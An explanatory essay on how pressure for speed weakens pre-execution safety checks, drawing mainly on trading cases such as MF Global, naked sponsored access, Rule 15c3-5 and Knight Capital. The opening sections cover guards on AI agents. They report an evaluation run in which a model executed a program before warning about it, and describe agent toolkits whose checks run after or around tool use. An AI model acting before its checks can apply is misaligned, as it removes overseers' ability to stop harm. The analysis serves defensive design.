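# How performance pressure removes safety checks from automated systems

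## What a pre-execution check is and how it can be weakened

Many automated systems test an action before they carry it out. A broker's computer compares an order with the money in the account, and a factory press stays still while its guard is open. These tests take time, and people who need speed or output sometimes remove them. In February 2008, a broker at the futures firm MF Global lost the company about $141 million on wheat contracts overnight. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *MF Global sacrificed risk protection for speed, CEO says* that chief executive Kevin Davis said the firm had deliberately disabled the controls on its internal terminals because they slowed down processing voice orders.

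A pre-execution check is a test that an action must pass before the system carries it out. The check needs information about the proposed action, a rule for sorting acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, and a way to hold the action back until it has applied the rule. On industrial machines, the check is usually an interlock, a device that stops the machine or keeps it from starting while a guard is open or a required condition is unmet. Software teams use continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each code change before or soon after developers merge it into the shared code. CI is a pre-execution check only if a failed test stops the merge or the release.

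The newest setting is the AI agent, an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or editing files. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a typical pre-execution check for agents. Before each tool call, a language model judge receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps and the full details of the proposed call, and returns "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", the whole task ends.

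A working check can easily lose its ability to stop an action. *APEX-Harm* (2026), an evaluation of agents in shared professional workspaces, includes a run in which Anthropic's model Opus 5 had to use a compiled helper program. The model sent one message with commands both to run the program and to take it apart for inspection. It gave its warning only after both commands had finished, when the program had already downloaded and executed a remote script. Developers can also deliberately let an agent act before a check finishes. OpenAI's *Guardrails* documents a toolkit that runs checks on the user's input alongside the agent by default. This reduces delay, but the agent may already have used its tools by the time a check fails. To make the check finish first, a developer has to change a setting.

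### What monitoring can and cannot do

After-the-fact monitoring is the review of actions already carried out. It can limit later harm but cannot prevent the first, and in a fast system a lot can happen before anyone steps in. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule that made pre-trade checks compulsory for brokers, gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, or $6,000 per order. If staff take two minutes to notice, 120,000 orders worth $720 million have already gone out. Faster detection reduces that total proportionally, but only a check before each order is sent can reduce it to zero. Real delays can be much longer than two minutes. The Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) cites the head of the Eurex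 exchange, who said that a US trading firm became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003 after an employee switched on an algorithm, and that the firm took 47 minutes to find out.

Monitoring also depends on failures leaving a visible sign. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured what happens when software applies an AI agent's edits to a file that has changed slightly since the agent read it. After a shift of a single line, edits that used line numbers went to the wrong place and corrupted 99.1% of files without raising any error. Edits that quoted the exact code to be replaced failed harmlessly when the quotation no longer matched. A test suite run afterwards would catch the corruption only if it covered the damaged lines.

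Monitoring is still needed alongside pre-execution checks. Althoubi's checks establish whether a command or edit can run as written, but not whether it is the right thing to do. The SEC's rule requires both pre-order limits and immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff.

### What a check costs, and who pays

The most obvious drawback is latency, the delay between requesting an action and its being done. How much this matters depends on the field. Althoubi's check on shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) took a median of 2.55 milliseconds once the program had read the relevant tool's help text. Nobody using a coding agent would notice that delay, but a high-frequency trader would, because such firms measure time in millionths of a second and pay to put their servers beside the exchange's. The Chicago Fed estimates that each 100 miles of distance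 adds about a millisecond, so the check would delay a trading firm's orders about as much as moving its server 250 miles away.

This delay can hurt the trader, since the price can move while the order waits. Leaving out the check puts the broker at risk. The SEC explains that under US rules, a broker is legally responsible for every order sent under its identifier, including orders from customers who connect directly to the exchange. The customer therefore often gains the speed while a separate firm is responsible for the loss, but the broker has a reason to agree because it wants the customer's business.

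A check can also lower throughput, the amount of work a system or team completes in a given time. An automated check can delay each action without lowering throughput, because a computer can test many actions at once, but a human reviewer has to take them one at a time. Under the approval procedure in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, an agent's run pauses at a sensitive action until someone approves or rejects it. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each request can clear 360 an hour, however many agents are waiting, and any backlog slows the team that has to deliver the work.

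A check can wrongly block a harmless action (a false positive) or let a dangerous one through (a false negative). Althoubi's command check caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of valid ones. All the false positives came from the part of the check that looked up each command's options in the tool's help text, because it sometimes missed real options. Four-fifths of the benchmark's commands were invalid, which makes the check's alarms look more reliable than they would be if invalid commands were rare. If only one command in a hundred were invalid, 10,000 commands would produce about 96 correct alarms and 990 false ones, and a user would soon learn to assume that an alarm was false.

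Althoubi argues that the tradeoff is still worthwhile, because an agent can recover from a false alarm by trying again, whereas silent damage triggers no recovery. This holds for a coding agent, but less well for a trader, whose blocked order may be worth nothing a second later. In either case, a false positive immediately affects the person whose harmless action is blocked, while a false negative may harm a customer, a bystander or the firm's owners.

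### Six ways to lose a check

Switching a check off is the plainest way to lose its protection. Most of the others leave it visibly in place.

- Disabling means that someone turns the check off, as Davis said MF Global had done on its internal terminals.
- An exemption lets some users, actions or routes skip a check that still applies to the rest. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, released new software in monitored stages but sent configuration changes to its whole network within seconds, as Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) recounts.
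- Sampling means checking only a fraction of actions: a team might run its slow tests on every tenth code change.
- A loosened limit still runs, but with a threshold so high that it rarely or never blocks. Merrill Lynch allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016).
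- An override occurs when a person lets a single action proceed after a check has flagged it. The weakness sets in when overriding becomes routine, as when a trader dismisses hundreds of warnings together.
- A check that fails open lets actions go ahead when the check itself breaks. One that fails closed stops them. Cloudflare decided in December 2025 that some of its traffic filters should fail open.

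Exemptions can be broader than their wording suggests. OpenAI's toolkit lets developers attach a check to any function tool they define, and the check runs on every call to that tool. These checks do not cover the built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer and applying patches to files, which are among the most powerful an agent can have. In a chain of several agents, input checks run only for the first agent. OpenAI documents both limits and advises developers to put validation next to the tool that produces the effect. A developer who has not read that documentation could reasonably believe the checks cover everything.

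Whether people override a check depends heavily on how the warning is presented to them. Trading systems distinguish a hard block, which an individual trader cannot override, from a soft block, which the trader can. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London-based securities firm entered a $444 billion basket of shares instead of one worth $58 million. The system produced 711 alerts, of which 65 were hard blocks. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a pop-up window that displayed 18 lines at a time and let the trader override all the soft blocks without scrolling through them. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. These warnings arrived all at once, but a similar problem, called approval fatigue, develops more slowly when people receive so many requests that they approve them without reading.

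Whether a check should fail open or fail closed depends on the system. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* fails closed on errors, invalid answers and timeouts, and OpenAI recommends the same for agents doing authorised cybersecurity work when a reviewer is unavailable. On 5 December 2025, a fault in Cloudflare's rule-processing code caused requests to return error pages for about 25 minutes, affecting customers who accounted for some 28% of the web traffic it served. In response, Cloudflare (2025) said that when a configuration file is corrupt, its system should in future log the error, then fall back to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. For a company whose customers mainly need their websites to stay up, letting some hostile traffic through for a while may well be the smaller harm.

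### Quiet removal and open decisions

Cloudflare's choice weakens a check, but the company made it in public, gave its reasons and expected to let some customers choose for themselves. In a quiet removal, by contrast, a check stops having effect without a recorded decision by anyone answerable for the risk. This does not require secrecy or bad intent. An engineer may raise a threshold to get through a busy afternoon and forget to lower it, or a new product may use a route that the old check never covered. Poor records make such changes hard to trace. The failings listed in the *Market Access Rule* guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, include annual reviews with no inventory of the controls and thresholds reviewed. Without that inventory, a firm has little to compare this year's limits with.

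Openly deciding to drop a check can be right, because some checks make a system much worse at its task and prevent nothing. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compared ways of stopping an agent from changing records before it had completed a verification step. One design restricted the agent's actions according to the phase of the task it appeared to have reached. Task success was 0.200 with this restriction and 0.462 without it, while the rates of unauthorised changes were 4.4% and 4.3%. Those results would be good reason to remove the restriction. A single rule applied to the tool call itself worked far better. None of 467 changes went through before verification, and task success was 0.490, statistically no different from the unrestricted agent's.

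Measurements can also make narrowing a check look harmless when it is not. Althoubi cut false positives from 10.0% to 7.0%, with no measured loss in detection, by no longer judging one ambiguous class of command options. But the benchmark contained no invalid options of that class, so it could not have shown a loss. A team that narrowed its own check on this evidence would be deciding openly, but would still be taking a risk that nobody had measured.

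### Evidence about motive

Why a check lost its effect is a separate question from how it did, and is usually harder to answer. The people who removed the check may say they did it for speed, or an investigator with access to documents and witnesses may find that they did. In other cases, commentators only assume this motive because removing the check saved time. An assumed motive is a hypothesis, so a case that rests on one cannot count as proof that people removed the check because of pressure for speed.

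Cloudflare wrote that its configuration changes bypassed staged tests because "the speed is a feature" that allowed it to respond quickly to attacks. The SEC reported Merrill Lynch's 5-million-share limit and its consequences but gave no reason for the limit. Someone may have set it high to let large orders pass without interruption, or may equally have entered a generous figure years earlier and never revisited it.

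The Chicago Fed also attributed MF Global's missing limits to a wish for faster trading, but its source was a newspaper story published within days of the loss, so its account does not strengthen the claim. The federal futures regulator, the CFTC, later gave a different account. According to its order, *In the Matter of MF Global Inc*, the control on the broker's position was misconfigured, the firm had not adequately tested it, and the firm believed that appropriate limits were in place. The order does not mention speed. If Davis was right, MF Global knowingly gave up protection for faster processing. If the regulator's findings are correct, the firm did not know the protection was missing. MF Global settled without admitting or denying those findings, so no hearing determined which account was correct.

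## Trading without pre-trade checks, 2005 to 2011

MF Global lost a check on the terminals its own staff used. In the same years, other US brokers sold fast-trading clients a route to the stock exchanges that had no broker's check. Speed was an openly stated attraction, so the motive is clearer here than in most cases. It is harder to establish how far the practice spread and how much competition pushed careful brokers towards it.

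### An order's path to the exchange

US stock exchanges admit only registered brokers as members, so a hedge fund or trading firm without its own broker registration has to trade under a broker's licence. Its order goes from its computer to the broker, then through the exchange's gateway to the matching engine, which pairs buyers with sellers. The firm, the broker and the exchange can each check the order along the way.

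The tests are simple. A price check compares the order's price with the current market price. It would catch an order for 2 shares at $2,000 from someone who meant to buy 2,000 shares at $2, an example the SEC (2010) gave when it made such checks compulsory. A size check caps the number of shares or contracts in one order. A credit check adds the new order to everything the client already has outstanding, and rejects it if the total exceeds the amount the broker has agreed to guarantee.

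Each test takes a few microseconds, which can be enough to lose a trade. When the market moves, a firm that has posted a price rushes to cancel it, while its rivals rush to trade at the old price. If two orders compete for the same trade, the first to arrive gets it, so a lead of ten microseconds can be worth as much as a lead of a thousand.

*Land of Sponsored Access*, by Sang Lee, an analyst at the consultancy Aite Group, put the industry average latency at about 450 microseconds for the network, 85 for the exchange gateway and 125 for the pre-trade risk checks. The checks therefore accounted for 19% of the total of about 660 microseconds. If each check takes five to ten microseconds, 125 microseconds is enough time for about 12 to 25 checks.

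Lee also gave total delays for the three ways a client could reach the market:

| Route | What happens to the order | Typical delay (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct market access | Passes through the broker's own trading system | 4,000–8,000 |
| Filtered sponsored access | Bypasses that system but still meets risk checks | 550–750 |
| Unfiltered ("naked") sponsored access | Bypasses both | 250–350 |

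The two sets of figures do not match exactly. Subtracting the 125 microseconds of checks from 660 leaves 535, which is well above the range for unfiltered access. Even the smallest gap between the filtered and unfiltered ranges is 200 microseconds. Presumably a client that gave up the filter also avoided some extra equipment or a detour on the network, though Lee does not explain the difference. Measured by the midpoints of the two ranges, going unfiltered saved about 350 microseconds out of 650, or roughly half the delay, although the checks themselves accounted for about a fifth of it.

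### The growth of naked access

Naked access exempted a few clients from the checks that brokers ran on ordinary customers' orders. These clients sent their orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier. Jonathan Spicer's Reuters article *"Naked access" now 38 pct of U.S. trading* covered a December 2009 study by Aite Group, which estimated that the practice grew from 9% of US share trading in 2005 to 38% in 2009. Filtered access, which kept the checks, grew only slightly over the same period. Aite put all sponsored access, naked and filtered, at half of US volume, so filtered access would have been about 12%.

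These percentages are estimates. According to Spicer, Aite drew on trading venues, brokers, technology vendors and trading firms, and added its own estimates. No public record at the time marked an order as unfiltered, so Aite had to rely on what participants told it. Lime Brokerage, a broker that opposed the practice, gave the SEC a range of 10% to 38%. A Nasdaq executive said in early 2009 that directly sponsored clients might account for more than 15% of that exchange's volume, which is far from Aite's 50% for the whole market, though the two may have used different definitions. The growth is credible because competing brokers and the regulator treated the practice as widespread, but the 38% figure is much less reliable than its frequent repetition suggests.

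The figure also measures completed trades. Lime thought the share of orders was probably much higher, and orders are what a pre-trade check would have tested. But an order that skipped the broker's checks may still have gone through others. Defenders of naked access told Lee that clients typically ran sophisticated checks of their own, within limits the broker had set beforehand, and that the exchange's checks and prompt reports of completed trades covered the rest. They also complained about false positives. Some trading strategies place large numbers of orders and cancel most of them, and a filter built to catch typing errors can wrongly flag that pattern as a fault.

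This defence is weak because the broker would be relying on a client's assurances about software it could not see running. The SEC understood that some brokers relied on such assurances, and that some could be unaware of the trading under their own identifiers. Reports of completed trades were a poor substitute for pre-trade checks because they came after the fact, and some exchanges sent them only at the end of the day.

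Spicer named Wedbush Morgan and Penson Financial as brokers that offered naked access, while JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs offered only filtered access. Filtered access was slower and cost more, which put cautious brokers at a disadvantage. The SEC knew of brokers that had declined to offer naked access because of the risk, and warned that without a rule "competitive and economic pressures" could compel them to start offering it. It named no broker that had already given way, but its warning describes how a check can disappear from a whole market even though most of the people involved would rather keep it.

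There was less evidence of actual harm. The SEC listed several trading accidents, including one in September 2008 when erroneous orders from a single participant drove Google's shares down by as much as 93%, but it did not say that naked access had caused that one. The closest example of harm from naked access was at Southwest Securities, which announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after weak controls let a client firm trade far beyond its credit limits. The case for a ban rested mainly on how large a loss could become, which MF Global's loss in the futures market had already shown.

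### MF Global, February 2008

According to the CFTC's order, MF Global's order-entry system was supposed to limit customers based on the money in their accounts, rejecting any order an account could not support. It was supposed to limit employees by the number of contracts they could hold open. Someone had to set each limit by hand.

On the evening of 26 February, the Memphis broker's personal account was $3,004 in debit. A customer with a debit balance could not have opened a position, but only a limit on contracts applied to the broker, and it did not work. The broker sold wheat futures from home through the night, betting that the price would fall. By 6 a.m. Chicago time, the position had reached 16,174 contracts for May delivery, more than three times the federal limit of 5,000 on speculative holdings.

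The broker bought back some contracts when the market reopened at 9:30, then sold more, and had a short position of 17,181 contracts at about 10:11. Three minutes later, the broker began buying them back. The price was climbing, and by 10:29 it had risen as far as the exchange allowed in one day. The trades lost $141,020,850, or roughly $8,200 a contract. MF Global paid the clearinghouse, the body that settles trades between members, because the broker could not.

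Monitoring did nothing to limit the loss. One employee in New York watched risk for all the firm's US operations until 11 p.m. Eastern time, and risk staff in Singapore and London were on duty after that, but none of them noticed the position. A member of the risk department found it by 10:40 a.m., more than sixteen hours after the evening session had opened. The firm took up to another 38 minutes to shut off the broker's access, and the broker had closed most of the position by then.

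There had been a warning a month earlier. On the night of 27 January, the same broker made 1,594 round-turn trades (a purchase and a matching sale each) with about $400 in the account, and made about $37,000 before fees. The broker's supervisor wrote in an email that the volume was "out of line" for the money involved, and forwarded the message to the branch manager. Neither told the compliance department, although company policy required it. The supervisor had also secretly lent the broker the money to trade with and was collecting repayment from the commissions on those trades, including a substantial payment from the January session. The supervisor therefore had a financial reason to let the trading continue, and the profit made it easier to treat the episode as harmless.

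Davis, the chief executive, had said the limit was not working because the firm wanted to handle telephone orders quickly. In *MF Global sacrificed risk protection for speed, CEO says*, he added that this broker had no active customers, only a former one "who hadn't traded in some time". If Davis was right about the reason, the firm had given up protection on this terminal for speed that its user did not need. The exemption applied to a type of terminal, and apparently nobody checked which users took telephone orders.

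The CFTC called the limit "misconfigured", a word that could also describe a limit an engineer had deliberately set so that it never blocked anything. The real conflict is over whether the firm knew, and both accounts might be true if one group had turned the control off for speed and another, in charge of supervision, never heard about it. That would be a quiet removal in the full sense, but no published evidence establishes it. A later report by the same trade publication, *MF Global reveals new safeguards*, repeated that the firm had deliberately disabled the controls and added that consultants had since "restored and tested" them. The word "restored" fits Davis's version slightly better, but it is a journalist's word and doesn't independently confirm that version.

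A researcher who counted such cases from enforcement orders alone would file MF Global under configuration errors, with no mention of speed. The CFTC did not need to investigate whether speed was the reason. It charged the firm with failure to supervise diligently, which requires proof that the supervision was inadequate or carelessly carried out, whatever the motive. The firm then settled, so no witness had to explain the setting under oath. Official records therefore probably undercount checks removed for speed. Press reports can overcount them, since one executive's statement may turn up in several articles and look like several confirmations. A careful count would record that MF Global certainly lost a check and that speed is disputed as the reason.

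The CFTC fined MF Global $10 million for this and three unrelated supervision failures. It also required the firm to document how it set limits on its electronic systems and every change to them, including who approved each change and when it took effect. Had MF Global kept that record before 2008, an investigator could have used it to settle who had made the limit ineffective and when.

### What trading firms told the Chicago Fed

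Interviews with people who had no accident to explain give better evidence of why firms reduced their checks. Chicago Fed researchers interviewed more than 30 exchanges, brokers, trading firms, clearing organisations and technology vendors about their controls. The resulting paper, *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), reported that most of the trading firms that had built their own systems applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies than to others. The firms said they did this to reduce latency.

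Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money, had experienced at least one errant algorithm, as had two of the four clearing brokers and every exchange. One trading firm had two. It added more pre-trade checks after the first, but repairing the faulty code introduced a bug that caused the second. A few firms said they put new strategies into live trading within minutes by adjusting old code.

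The researchers found no clear pattern in the causes of the runaway algorithms and did not report whether firms with fewer checks had more accidents, so their findings do not show that missing checks were the cause. The sample was also small. One companion paper drew on five brokers (*How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (2012)), another on four clearing organisations (*How Do Clearing Organizations Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (2012)), and a third on five exchanges. That leaves roughly half the interviews for vendors and trading firms together, so the two-thirds figure probably describes a dozen companies at most. The interviews do establish that reducing checks for speed was an ordinary practice at several firms, and that these firms were willing to say so to a central bank's researchers.

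The interviews also help explain why so little of this came to light. Carol Clark and Ranjan (2011), in *How Do Exchanges Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?*, found that each party could assume another was doing the checking. Technology vendors said that some clearing brokers, competing for business, might set no limits for directly connected clients. Staff at one exchange said a group of proprietary firms had no checks of their own and relied entirely on the exchange's. Staff at another said credit risk was the clearing house's concern. One exchange could detect a faulty algorithm only if it moved prices sharply, and would have missed one that built up a position slowly.

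### Rule 15c3-5

The SEC proposed Rule 15c3-5 in January 2010, adopted it that November and required compliance from July 2011. The rule applies to any broker with access to a stock exchange or a similar trading system, and covers the broker's own trades as well as its clients'. The broker must have automated controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. The credit calculation must count orders when the client enters them, because a fast algorithm could far exceed its limit before completed trades were counted. The broker may count orders that are unlikely to be filled at less than their full value.

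The rule also requires the financial controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so only the broker's own staff can decide to raise a client's limit, even in the middle of a trading day. A broker may buy its checking software from an outside company or use tools that an exchange provides, but it may not rely on software that the client built or maintains. One commenter argued that clients' technology could be just as effective. The SEC accepted that some clients had good systems but still refused to let brokers rely on them, because a client in charge of the controls would in effect be policing itself. Clients may add stricter limits of their own. The only exception is that a broker may assign certain regulatory checks, by written contract, to a client that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better.

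Each year the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. One commenter objected that a chief executive was unlikely to be a specialist in risk software and would probably have to hire a consultant. Others suggested that another officer, such as the chief risk officer, or an outside firm should certify instead. The SEC kept the requirement because it wanted the most senior person to be responsible. It replied that specialists would do most of the work, and estimated that the chief executive would spend five hours a year on it. That is not enough time to examine a trading system, but certifying the controls makes it harder for a chief executive to deny responsibility for them later.

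Nearly all of the 47 comment letters supported the SEC's general aim. Many of the objections to the details concerned speed:

- One commenter wrote that delays from a risk system independent of the client "could destroy the business model" of some brokers and options traders.
- Another said that some small proprietary firms would no longer be viable, because their algorithms would not work after the extra delay.
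- Small brokers argued that naked access had let them offer speeds that larger rivals achieved through their own direct connections.

The SEC conceded much of this, writing that the rule would probably increase latency, reduce liquidity (the ease of finding someone to trade with) and raise trading costs, and that it might limit the algorithmic trading of some smaller firms. It answered that preventing unfiltered access justified these drawbacks and that the ban would apply to every broker equally. It also clarified that an order needed only one layer of checks, however many brokers handled it. The SEC estimated that compliance would cost about $113 million a year across 1,375 brokers, a figure some firms considered far too low. It did not estimate the cost of the delay or the losses the rule would prevent, so its conclusion that the benefits were greater was a judgement about rare disasters.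 That judgement was reasonable, given how much one employee with an overdrawn account had cost MF Global in a single night.

The rule applies to securities, so it would not have covered that night's trading in wheat futures, which fall under the CFTC. The CFTC adopted its own rules for futures brokers in April 2012. The securities rule also let brokers choose their own thresholds, provided the controls were "reasonably designed". Knight Capital lost $440 million in August 2012, a year after compliance with the rule began.

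### Why it matters where the check sits

Rule 15c3-5 required every broker to run checks, but brokers could still compete on how fast their checks ran. The Chicago Fed found some brokers advertising how quickly they could check an order, and saw a risk that others would loosen their checks to keep up. Suppose two trading firms can each reach the exchange in 300 microseconds, and a broker's check adds 125. If both firms accept the check, they arrive together at 425 microseconds. If only one skips it, that firm arrives first. If both skip it, they arrive together at 300, and neither has any protection. Each firm gains an advantage by skipping the check, whatever the other does, so both may end up without a check that both would have been content to keep.

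If the exchange runs the check, neither firm loses its place because of it. Both orders arrive at 300 microseconds and wait another 125, in the order in which they came, and neither firm can skip the wait. The Chicago Fed observed that pre-trade checks at an exchange add latency "equitably and uniformly" for everyone trading there. Wedbush, a broker that had offered naked access, made a similar argument to the SEC. It proposed applying certain filters to all orders, sponsored or not, which it said would remove the difference in speed and so encourage firms to use them. Several other brokers asked for exchanges to run some of the checks. The SEC allowed brokers to use the exchanges' tools but kept the responsibility with the broker, which is legally answerable for the orders.

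Leaving all the checks to the exchanges had practical problems. An exchange's checks delay all its traders equally, but a trader who dislikes the delay can often buy the same share on another exchange that runs fewer checks. Exchanges were competing hard for that business, and three of the five in Clark and Ranjan's study named competition as a leading worry. An exchange also sees only part of a client's trading. One official asked how an exchange where a firm had sold $1 trillion of shares would know that the firm had not bought $1 trillion somewhere else. Only one of the five exchanges had credit limits. A broker can divide a client's limit among exchanges, but this is clumsy. In the SEC's example, a client with $1 million of credit gets $200,000 at each of five exchanges and cannot use what is left over at one to trade more at another. Price and size checks suit an exchange much better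 because it can run them without knowing about the client's other trades.

Delaying all firms equally removes only one reason to weaken a check. All five exchanges capped order size and had some form of price limit, but a few accepted orders outside the price limit from market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. Another exchange let market makers set some of their own pre-trade limits. Staff there told Clark and Ranjan that most had set them so high that they gave no protection. A high limit presumably takes as long to check as a low one, so these firms probably gained no speed this way. They may have wanted to make sure that the exchange never rejected their orders.

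## Trading after pre-trade checks became law

US brokers had to comply with Rule 15c3-5, the SEC's rule on pre-trade checks, from July 2011, but some still gave clients market access with too little control. Wedbush, which had offered naked access before the rule, agreed in 2014 to pay $2.44 million and admit wrongdoing. The SEC had accused it of letting thousands of "essentially anonymous" overseas traders into US markets, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). But the larger accidents happened at firms that did run checks, and regulators blamed neglect far more often than haste.

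### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Some of it went through an automated router called SMARS, which split a customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that the accident began with Power Peg, an old function in that router.

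Power Peg originally had a counter, which added up the shares already traded for a parent order and stopped the router once the order was complete. Suppose a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router sent child orders for 100 at a time. After ten of them had traded, the counter would prevent an eleventh. It was in effect a pre-execution check on every further child order. Knight lost it in stages:

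1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. Power Peg could no longer tell when an order was complete. Nobody retested it, so nobody found out.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. It meant to delete Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes/no marker on an order, to activate the new code.
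4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody did.
5. On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed another $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold but did not have. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions, slightly above the commonly quoted $440 million.

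Most of Knight's checks for mistaken orders ran before orders reached the router. They tested the 212 customer orders, which had nothing wrong with them. No check compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would probably not have stopped them. The router had a price check that kept orders within 9.5% of the best available price, but it exempted orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, including the 212.

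The unwanted trades collected in an internal account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit could have acted almost immediately. Knight relied instead on people watching a screen. Senior staff saw the account filling up when the market opened, but the display did not show the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several other sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones were coming from.

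Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

Knight had a chance to prevent this before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody at Knight had the job of acting on them, so this was not a case of approval fatigue.

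The SEC did not find that Knight had left out a check to gain speed, or that managers had rushed the technicians, though the case is often told as one of a firm in too much of a hurry. There is some reason to suspect haste, since the exchange's programme began on 1 August, less than a month after the SEC approved it on 3 July. But Knight installed the code in stages over several days, as a careful team would, and it had broken the counter seven years earlier. The speed of trading certainly made the accident bigger. The SEC wrote that fast automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event", which explains the scale of the damage but does not explain why the checks were missing.

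The SEC did find neglect. It wrote that Knight had "inadvertently disabled" the counter in the 2005 change. The firm's later reviews missed the gaps. Before the rule took effect, Knight's staff concluded that the firm complied, mainly by listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

A smaller accident in October 2011 should have prompted a broader review. On a Monday morning, one of Knight's trading desks was still using test data from a weekend disaster drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule required, without noticing that, because of a drafting error, it stated only that the firm had "processes"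 for complying. The SEC (2013) thought a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the larger accident, and fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Merrill Lynch's limits

In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch for setting its order limits too high. For one stock, the limit was 5 million shares per order, equal to 63 days of normal trading. The SEC concluded that limits this high were "ineffective". Some of Merrill's trading strategies had limits as high as 25 million shares, which the firm cut to 50,000 after the investigation began. The size of that cut suggests that the business had never needed the higher limit.

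*Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a summary of the case on the legal blog SEC Actions, describes two of the resulting errors. In September 2012 a trader sent an order for 200,000 shares of Tyco to the market all at once, although the customer had asked to spread it over the day, and the price rose 4% in less than two seconds. In April 2013 the firm used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99%, again in less than two seconds. Both orders were far below 5 million shares and far above 50,000. The SEC counted at least 15 such disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014 and fined Merrill $12.5 million, then its largest penalty under the rule.

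Senior managers of the trading businesses had chosen many of the thresholds, according to SEC Actions. These were hard blocks, so a low threshold would have stopped some legitimate large orders. Managers with revenue to earn therefore had a reason to set thresholds high, but there is no evidence that this was why they did. Periodic reviews confirmed that the controls were functioning as expected, but didn't consider whether the thresholds were low enough to be useful. A limit of 25 million shares would pass such a review as long as it blocked larger orders.

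The SEC blamed the high limits on neglect. One of its enforcement chiefs said Merrill had failed to evaluate its controls adequately "despite multiple red flags". The agency did not attribute them to a wish for faster trading or to too many alerts.

### Latour and a check that other people could change

Latour Trading, a high-frequency firm that traded with its own money, shared part of its computer system with its parent company, Tower Research. Some Tower employees could change the code without Latour's knowledge or approval. In June 2011 Tower introduced an error in one such change, and Latour began sending orders that broke US market rules, as described in the SEC's *Latour Trading Charged With Market Structure Rule Violations* (2015).

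The orders were intermarket sweep orders. US rules generally require a trade to take place at the best price displayed on any exchange. An exchange can execute a sweep order immediately, even if another exchange is showing a better price, because the sender must also send orders to take the better prices. In effect, the exchange skips its own check and relies on the sender's. Latour's check was faulty, and between October 2010 and August 2014 the firm sent about 12.6 million orders that did not meet the requirements, causing more than 1.1 million trades at prices worse than the best available.

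Latour did not have adequate surveillance to detect these trades afterwards. The faulty orders earned it about $2.8 million in trading profits and exchange rebates, so it had no large loss like the one that made Knight's error obvious within minutes. Latour corrected many of its problems only by October 2012 and the rest by August 2014. It repaid the money with interest and paid a $5 million penalty.

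The SEC found that the coding error was the chief cause, and that Latour lacked the "direct and exclusive control" over its checks that the rule required. It did not find that Latour had dropped a check for speed, though the firm's business and the kind of order involved might suggest that. The failure was again due to neglect, this time because Latour paid too little attention to who could change the code.

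### Goldman Sachs and the lifted circuit breakers

Goldman Sachs used a computer system to match its tentative offers to trade options with orders from its customers. The offers were supposed to stay inside the system until it found a match. On 20 August 2013, a configuration error turned them into live orders priced at $1, and the system sent about 16,000 to options exchanges in less than an hour.

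Two checks should have limited the damage. The first compared an order's price with the market, but Goldman used much wider price bands before the market opened than during normal hours. The SEC (2015) said that bands like the daytime ones would have stopped thousands of the orders. The second was a set of circuit breakers that cut off outgoing messages when they exceeded a certain rate. These triggered, but an employee lifted several of them. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, staff did this repeatedly before the opening and for two minutes after it.

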